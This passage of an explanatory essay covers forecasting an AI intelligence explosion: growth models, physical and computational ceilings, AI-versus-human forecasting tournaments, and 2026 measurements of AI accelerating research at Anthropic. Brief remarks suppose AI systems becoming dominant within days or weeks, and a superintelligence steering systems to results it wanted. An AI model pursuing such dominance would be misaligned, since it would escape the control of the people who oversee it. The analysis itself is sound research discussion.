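Waiting and watching would not narrow this range relative to the time remaining. After any improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, so the standard deviation remains 0.136 times the average time left. When an average of 5.6 months remain, the standard deviation is about three weeks, but as many improvements now arrive in three weeks as arrived in 2.3 months at the start. The forecast date also jumps earlier whenever an improvement arrives and drifts later while nobody finds one.

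This makes it hard to plan a response. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes a year to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. If each improvement doubles capability, preparations have to begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In their example, doublings take 4.5 months when the process starts, so preparations would have to begin before AI had fully automated the research.

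### How late an observer would notice

Li and colleagues consider whether an idealized observer could recognize a runaway early. The observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows how often improvements arrived at first, and knows that this rate has either stayed constant or risen by a known percentage with each improvement. After n improvements, the observer decides once which of the two is happening.

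Later waits provide more evidence than early ones, because the two hypotheses differ more about them. The total evidence grows roughly as ℓ²n³, where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h) measures how much each improvement raises the rate. To keep both the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real acceleration to 5%, the observer needs about

n = (12 × 1.645² / ℓ²)^(1/3)

improvements, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds 5% of the time. With improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.0372 and n comes to 28.6. The formula is precise only when ℓ is very small, and Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30.

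The thirtieth improvement arrives after an average of 17.0 × (1 − 0.9635^30), or 11.4 months, which also matches their tables. This is about 67% of the average time to the explosion. By then, A is 17 times its starting value and improvements arrive three times as often as at first.

The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement raises capability by | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Share of average time passed by then |
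|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 40% |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 67% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 91% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because h has no direct counterpart in the data and it isn't clear what should count as one improvement. If improvements vary in size, the explosion date is even harder to predict than it is with equal improvements and the same average date.

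Real observers would also lack some of the advantages in the example. If they didn't know the starting rate, they would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, according to an estimate that Li and colleagues have not proved. In the 10% case that means about 48 improvements, by which point 83% of the average time has passed. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number would be enough. Outsiders also see only papers and model releases, not the improvements themselves, and some of what they see turns out to be mistaken. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. But real observers may have information that the model leaves out, such as what researchers tell them about their work.

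### When the exponent is uncertain

Uncertainty about ε matters more than luck. In the smooth version of the model, the time to the explosion is 1/(ε × 0.154) months, which is 16.7 months if ε is 0.39 but almost 14 years if ε is 0.039. If we cannot rule out values of ε just above zero, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t when t is large. The average wait is then infinite, even for someone who is certain that an explosion will come.

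Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published estimate that puts r between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability. On one reasonable reading of that range, r has a 26% chance of being below 1, in which case no explosion occurs. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. A forecaster could therefore sensibly give a median date but not an average one.

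The date also depends on people's decisions, which a forecaster would have to predict too. In the smooth model, if developers permanently moved half of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, the explosion would take 2.6 times as long to arrive. If the share they moved rose with capability, to 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times, growth would be only exponential.

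### Why a fixed delay prevents the explosion

The model so far assumes that each improvement speeds up research at once. Suppose instead that developers need a fixed time D to deploy it. The AI workforce then depends on capability as it was D earlier, and the smooth equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ,

where c and k are constants. Writing B for A^β simplifies this to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

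where C is another constant. Over any period of length D, the right side depends only on values that B had before the period began. Those values are finite, so B is still finite when the period ends, and the same argument applies to the next period. Capability therefore never becomes infinite, however large r is. Li and colleagues prove that the random version cannot explode either, which agrees with Ord's result about generation time.

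Growth can still be extreme. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r every D. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold after one doubling and a trillionfold after two. A forecaster could still try to predict when capability will pass a given level, but there would be no explosion date to predict. The proof covers only systems in which all the feedback passes through the delay, so it might fail if some improvements took effect immediately.

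### What a finite record cannot settle

Li and colleagues assume an observer who knows that growth follows one of two specified curves. Ord warns that without a strong assumption like this, no finite set of measurements can show whether growth is singular. The answer depends on how growth behaves at every level of capability up to infinity, and the measurements cover only a few of those levels.

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite at every date. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion. A period of slow growth would not rule out a singularity, because faster growth later could make up for it. Measurements of AI are also noisy, and near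 the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches a singularity, a tiny difference determines which one happens.

A curve can also go to infinity merely because of the scale used to measure progress. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of tasks right, and this figure rises by one percentage point a month. After ten months it reaches 100%, which is impressive but not mysterious. But the average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten. This growth fits the standard growth equation with p equal to 2.

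A coordinate singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite only because of the choice of coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, though physicists took decades to establish this. Ord thinks the time horizon, the measure of task length published by the AI evaluator METR, could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

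Switching to a logarithmic scale is less misleading. If A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two can't create or remove a singularity, but it can change whether growth looks steady or fast. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points every year improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

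One well-known singularity date has already passed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate. If that rate is proportional to the population N, then

N = K / (t* − t),

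where K is a constant, and N becomes infinite at the date t*. They fitted a curve of almost exactly this form to nearly 2,000 years of estimates and announced that t* was Friday, 13 November 2026. People would not starve, they wrote, but be "squeezed to death".

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the curve fit the estimates well, with a typical difference of about 7%, and the forecast extended the record by only about 4%.

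The formula also held up for a generation. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the population began to fall behind the forecasts around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. For 2023 the formula gives roughly 50 billion people, but the actual number was 8.06 billion, according to Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

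Other researchers date the break differently. Yakovenko finds that a similar curve, with its singularity in 2030, fits the years from 1700 to 2000 but fails after that. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, find that population growth switched from accelerating to slowing around 1970, possibly because of better education. These dates may be compatible, because a change in the growth rate takes time to show up in the total population. If so, somebody who watched only the total could have trusted the old curve for twenty years or more after growth had changed.

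The curve failed because people had fewer children. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for this choice. The formula did not, but Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster and his co-authors had also calculated that stopping growth would mean cutting the birth rate by about half.

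Two newer papers fit curves to roughly 12,000 years of population history, but they have not settled what happens next either. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) cites a United Nations figure that is already about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower. Zaccone and Trachenko's equation gives about 74 billion people in 2260 if the present trend continues, which they consider unsustainable. If the Earth's limited capacity began to restrain growth now, the equation gives a halving of the population by 2064.

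Anyone who fits such a curve to AI progress faces the same difficulty, because past data may contain no sign of whatever will eventually make progress depart from the curve. But the population formula was useful for three decades, and its failure does not show that AI progress will slow down before AI has advanced a great deal.

Uncertainty about when an intelligence explosion will happen is separate from uncertainty about what it will produce. Seismologists can't say in which year a fault will slip, but they know what the shaking will do to brick houses. The evidence on timing makes the date of a given capability uncertain, but it doesn't show that the results would be unpredictable in any other way.

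## Limits on how capable any intelligence could become

Capability becomes infinite in some growth equations, though hardly anyone who uses them expects this to happen. More people believe that a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. In 1998 Michael Nielsen objected that people were using this belief as an excuse not to think about the future. He wrote that even if the belief is true, we still have to find out what those laws allow, and we don't understand the limits very well.

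### Where self-improvement might stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might level off.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments to learn about the world, can lose a game that favors its opponent, and can't predict some chaotic systems or other agents. |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best possible machine still needs matter and energy, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. |
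| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer. |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same computer. |
| Training data | The data may leave out what an AI needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. |
| Earlier limits | The AI that starts the process may have limitations that stop it sooner. |

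In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always win, so a superintelligence that moves second will lose to anyone who has memorized the winning strategy.

Ord notes that people sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and so they model a superintelligence as omniscient or perfectly rational. If they are right, every explosion ends at the same level, and we can predict a good deal about the result from the theory of perfect reasoning. But if an explosion stops at a lower level, where it ends may depend on the chips, algorithms and data it started with, so the abilities of the resulting, less powerful superintelligence might be harder to predict.

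We might get little warning of a ceiling. The standard equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = g × A × (1 − A/K),

where A is capability, g is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, capability grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and nobody could detect this in noisy measurements. If A doubles every year at first, it takes about six and a half years to go from 1% of the ceiling to 50%, where growth is half as fast as it would otherwise be. Ord suggests that the drag could come from running out of possible improvements, or from the strain of managing an ever larger and more complex system. The strain could stop progress long before anyone had built an optimal machine.

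### Energy and matter

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information, for example by resetting a memory cell without keeping a record of what was in it. The minimum for one bit is

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a meter, could erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

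Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations a second and draws 700 watts. Each calculation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or some 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a conventional circuit for one such calculation has on the order of a thousand logic gates, each of which discards about a bit, so the chip uses something like 250,000 times the minimum for the whole calculation. Newer chips are a few times more efficient.

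Silicon chips may never close this gap. Heat flips a switch at random with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is now the energy barrier that holds the switch in place. For a switch to fail only once in 10²⁰ uses, the barrier must be about 46 kT. If the switch loses that much energy as heat each time, it uses 66 times Landauer's minimum, not counting losses in the wires. So chips could stop improving well short of the physical limit, which is what Ord means by a hardware ceiling.

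Landauer's bound applies only to erasure. A computer that reverses its steps instead of erasing intermediate results can in principle use far less energy, though nobody has built a large one.

The supply of energy is also limited, but the limit is far above what we use now. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. If our energy use doubled every year, it would match the sun's whole output after 44 years. With a 250,000-fold gain in efficiency, that output would allow about five billion billion times as much computing as today's chips could do with all the energy we now use.

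Growth would then have to slow down. Ord points out that expansion beyond the solar system is slow, because nothing travels faster than light and the reachable volume grows only with the cube of time. A civilization that had spread at a steady speed for 1,000 years would need another 1,000 to control eight times as much space, whereas something that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. A mind that needed a whole galaxy's resources would therefore be at least tens of thousands of years away.

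### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. Suppose a hospital needs a nursing schedule that satisfies a long list of rules, and making one involves 300 yes-or-no choices. Checking a proposed schedule against the rules is easy, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible schedules, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional choice doubles the number, so a computer a trillion times faster could search through every schedule in the same time for only about 40 more choices.

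A better method might avoid the search. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but most researchers believe it doesn't. If they're right, no method can solve every large scheduling problem quickly, even for a superintelligence. If P does equal NP and a practical method exists, a machine that found it could also prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof, and the limit on how capable a machine could become would be much higher than most researchers expect.

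Computer scientists have proved that, for some problems, the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the input. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, in which the input is a short description of an enormous logic circuit and the task is to work out the circuit's output.

However, these limits apply to the hardest cases and to exact answers. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. The hospital would probably be happy with a schedule that broke one minor rule. Intractable problems prevent a superintelligence from being perfect, but it could still be much better than we are.

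### Forecasts of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that we measure the starting state with an error of a, and that errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a time τ. After a time t the error is a × e^(t/τ). If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches b, it lasts for

t = τ × ln(b/a).

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides a by 1,000, which adds only τ × ln 1,000, or about 6.9τ. To add another 6.9τ, we would have to measure a million times more precisely than at first.

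The benefit of more precise measurements depends on τ. For the orbits of the inner planets, τ is about five million years, so measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend a forecast by 35 million years. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the same improvement adds only 20 days. Even 20 days is optimistic, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

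In 2016 the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty fundamentally limits intelligence, since more computing power doesn't help once uncertainty dominates. Kaj Sotala replied in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that even if prediction has limits, people may be nowhere near them.

To estimate how much room there is for improvement, Sotala turned to research on human experts. People become skilled when their field has stable patterns and they find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots have these advantages, but court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't, and long experience improves their performance much less.

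Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-range political forecasting impossible. They pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been born a girl, and history would then have gone very differently, though nobody can say how. A superintelligence could not have predicted how either, because nobody in the 1870s had the data it would have needed.

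Sotala concluded that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, perhaps mastering subjects that are now too hard for people. He found that the limits of prediction put no meaningful upper bound on AI's abilities in practice. He also found no firm minimum for the time AI would need to become superhuman, so he could not rule out AI systems becoming dominant within days or weeks. The lack of a known minimum is a weak reason to expect AI to advance that quickly, but it is enough to answer the claim that chaos makes such speed impossible.

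Lawrence's argument also assumes that acting well requires seeing far ahead, which is often untrue. Nobody could predict a cyclist's exact wobble ten seconds from now, but the cyclist stays upright by correcting each small error as it appears. A superintelligence could likewise get the result it wanted from a system it couldn't forecast, as long as it could keep watching and intervening.

### Waiting for results

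In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Max More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superfast mind would "need to conduct experiments and await their results", and would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. He expected these needs to hold back even a mind well beyond ours.

Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for trials. If they thought a million times faster, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.67 times as fast.

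In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They still think it likely that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

A more intelligent researcher might also need fewer experiments. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibers to find a good light bulb filament. A chemist who knew what we now know about tungsten would have skipped nearly all of them, although that knowledge came partly from other experiments. A superintelligence could run many trials at once and choose them better, but it couldn't learn in a week whether a treatment still works after ten years, unless some early sign reliably predicted the outcome.

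More's argument therefore concerns the speed of change, not how capable a mind could eventually become. It is strongest against the claim that everything would change within days. It also implies that outsiders could foresee some results, because trials, factories and power stations take time and are hard to hide.

### Thorstad's case against a rapid explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and so needs very strong evidence. He also thinks that good ideas get harder to find, that any part of the work that can't speed up will hold back the rest, and that chips are approaching physical limits. Finally, he argues that enormous increases in computing power have led to only modest gains in performance.

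Those who predict an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, and growth models don't fully meet it because their estimates are noisy. These models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, which prevents an explosion only if the difficulty rises fast enough. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, since nobody has measured how much they would slow automated research.

Thorstad and his opponents can both be right about chips. Silicon might stop improving soon even though physics would allow computers hundreds of thousands of times more efficient. An intelligence explosion would then depend on better software until somebody developed a different kind of hardware, which could take years.

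Thorstad supports the claim about modest gains with examples from fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvement. Ord's point about the logarithmic scale of chess ratings is a reply to this. If ten times as much computing power adds 400 points, a program's odds against a fixed opponent also rise tenfold, in proportion to the computing power.

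This answer works less well for the weather. Farmers and sailors care about how many days ahead they can trust a forecast, and because weather is chaotic, each extra day is harder to gain than the last. Whether returns are poor depends on what people want from the improvement.

### Tasks with little room above human skill

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that AI will leave people far behind. In their view, people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to their brains, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They expect AI to far surpass human performance in only a few real-world tasks, as it has in chess, where speed limits human players. In many other tasks, they think trained people already perform close to the limit set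 by "irreducible error".

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. In the version Sotala uses, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened gets 2(1 − p)², so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.5. Suppose that some kind of event happens 70% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the cases in which it happens from the rest. The best strategy is to say 70% every time, which gives an average of

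0.7 × 2 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 2 × 0.7² = 0.42.

Some prediction errors are irreducible, meaning that no amount of intelligence could remove them, but it is hard to know which ones. A face-down card from a shuffled deck seems as random as a coin toss to most people, but someone who watched the shuffle closely may know which card it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

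Past forecasting tournaments are a reason for caution about where the limit lies. Sotala describes a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, so the analysts' accuracy was not the limit. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37 (lower is better), equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 65% and 57% respectively. By the end of the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%, though the questions had changed.

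AI systems have now caught up, or nearly caught up, with the professional forecasters who succeeded the superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI bots competes against a team of professionals. The questions include how many cars Tesla will deliver and whether OpenAI will file to go public. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

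| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but nine had done so in the spring.

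Another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty.

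Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in this comparison worked largely alone, though they do better in teams, and rarely updated their answers. It also suspected some AI systems of copying prediction markets, because one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

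These are good objections to ForecastBench, but the Metaculus tournaments avoid most of them by testing the bots against a team of people on the same new questions. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus in July as evidence that professionals were winning by a large margin. In September, Metaculus published its spring results, which showed that the margin had nearly disappeared.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held, because the bots have matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. But the results don't show that people are near the limit, because bots about to overtake the professionals would also pass through a score of zero. Scores that stayed at zero for several years while AI kept improving at other things would be good evidence of a ceiling.

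Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, tried to estimate how much more accurate forecasting could become. The researcher Daniel Reeves had argued that it could improve only a little, because a study he co-wrote in 2010 found prediction markets only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for football games and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replied that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professionals improve on simple guesses by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

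Alexander then considered an event that will happen but that a good prediction market puts at 50%. Using three rough analogies with past improvements, he estimated that the best possible AI would on average put it at 54%, 56% or 62%. He acknowledged that these figures were rough, and gave about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people. A trader or an insurer who made thousands of such forecasts could profit greatly from even a four-point improvement.

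The tournaments also leave out some of the forecasts that matter most. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that experts still thought AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Planners need such answers to choose between policies. But a team of superforecasters may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, whereas an AI system can answer far more questions for the same money. Even if neither can be more accurate, AI would still have this advantage, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't address.

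### How much room is left

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 how far AI could improve over the following decade. They expected the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before it ran into limits such as the supply of electricity. Over the same period, they expected training algorithms to become 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these gains would be equivalent to training with ten million times as much computing power.

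For comparison, they estimate a similar ten-million-fold increase between GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose text was grammatical but mostly meaningless, and GPT-4, a 2023 model that could answer sophisticated questions about law and science. They also expect 10,000 times as much computing power for running the finished models. Multiplying the expected increases gives a 10¹¹-fold increase in AI research effort.

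That scenario assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development. If it does, MacAskill and Moorhouse think algorithms could improve by another factor of a million, and they put the total at 10¹⁶. Their separate factors multiply to about 10¹⁷, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

They think there is room for such gains because people learn so efficiently. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ calculations by adulthood, so an AI system that needed 10²⁹ to become as capable as a person would be 100,000 times less efficient. They expect the best possible algorithms to be far better than the brain, which can use only methods that neurons can carry out. If the rule for training AI systems efficiently also applies to brains, a brain should ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than anyone takes in during a lifetime.

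The comparison may be too generous to the brain. A baby inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI training starts from random numbers, so part of the 100,000-fold gap may come from having to catch up with evolution. The gap also measures inputs rather than ability. A system with 10¹⁶ times the resources might be only a few percentage points better at predicting elections.

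### Ceilings as predictions

None of the limits we can calculate would keep machines close to human ability at every task. Landauer's bound allows computers hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than today's, and even intractable problems often have good approximate solutions. The lower ceilings on Ord's list might stop progress much sooner, but nobody knows where they are. The existence of limits is therefore a good argument against expecting infinite or godlike capability, but a weak one against expecting machines far more capable than we are.

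We can also know some of the limits on future minds. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen pointed out that the proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. We can similarly work out what a technology will never do long before anyone can describe it. If our physics is right, we can predict that no superintelligence will send a signal faster than light or erase information using less energy than Landauer's minimum.

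Such predictions concern only results, and they rule out much less than we would like. For example, light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. However intelligent a machine on Mars becomes, it can't receive a question from Earth and get a reply back within six minutes of the question being sent. But it might guess the question and send an answer before the question arrives.

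## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Every growth model of an intelligence explosion contains a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI. Part of this loop is now visible. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Such stories show that AI helps with the research, but not how much faster progress has become. Several groups tried to measure that in 2026.

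### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

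The main public evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes its unreleased models. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended on the method it used.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
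| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear specifications.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Without AI's help, on the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life". So METR mostly measured people working faster with AI, which is at most an early stage of recursive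 self-improvement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and said it removed this evidence to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that a member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

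*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It isn't obvious which answer would have suited the company, because fast progress attracts investors but also prompts calls for regulation. The 80% estimate is the judgment of informed outsiders who saw the data, which makes it better evidence than a company's own statement but much weaker than published figures would be.

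Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the true figure might be 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

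### Other explanations for the faster pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation. The best models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to train models to reason at length before answering. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI assistants, which were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist suggests that the later one may also have come from the change in training methods, which reached Anthropic a year later.

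METR partly agrees with this, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast since then, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. We may be able to tell the explanations apart later. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, whereas a one-off change in training would leave it roughly constant at the new level.

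The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, people outside Anthropic could not have seen the acceleration clearly from the products they were using.

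### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers may have sped up much more than progress has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows because software improves and because companies use more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
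2. Researchers need computers for their experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed to keep up the new pace goes on rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much labor as people alone would supply.

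Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits. But the second step assumes that λ, the exponent on researchers in Jones's equation, is ½. Chan, Winter and colleagues used a λ of 1.40 for their timetable, and with that value the same improvement would take only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much labor. METR's figure could therefore imply a tenfold speed-up, but this depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

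More direct evidence also gives a wide range. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The company warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, the figure would still imply that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some colleagues disagreed. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) thought AI had made their work three times as fast but between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Both estimates may be wrong, since Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed some programmers down.

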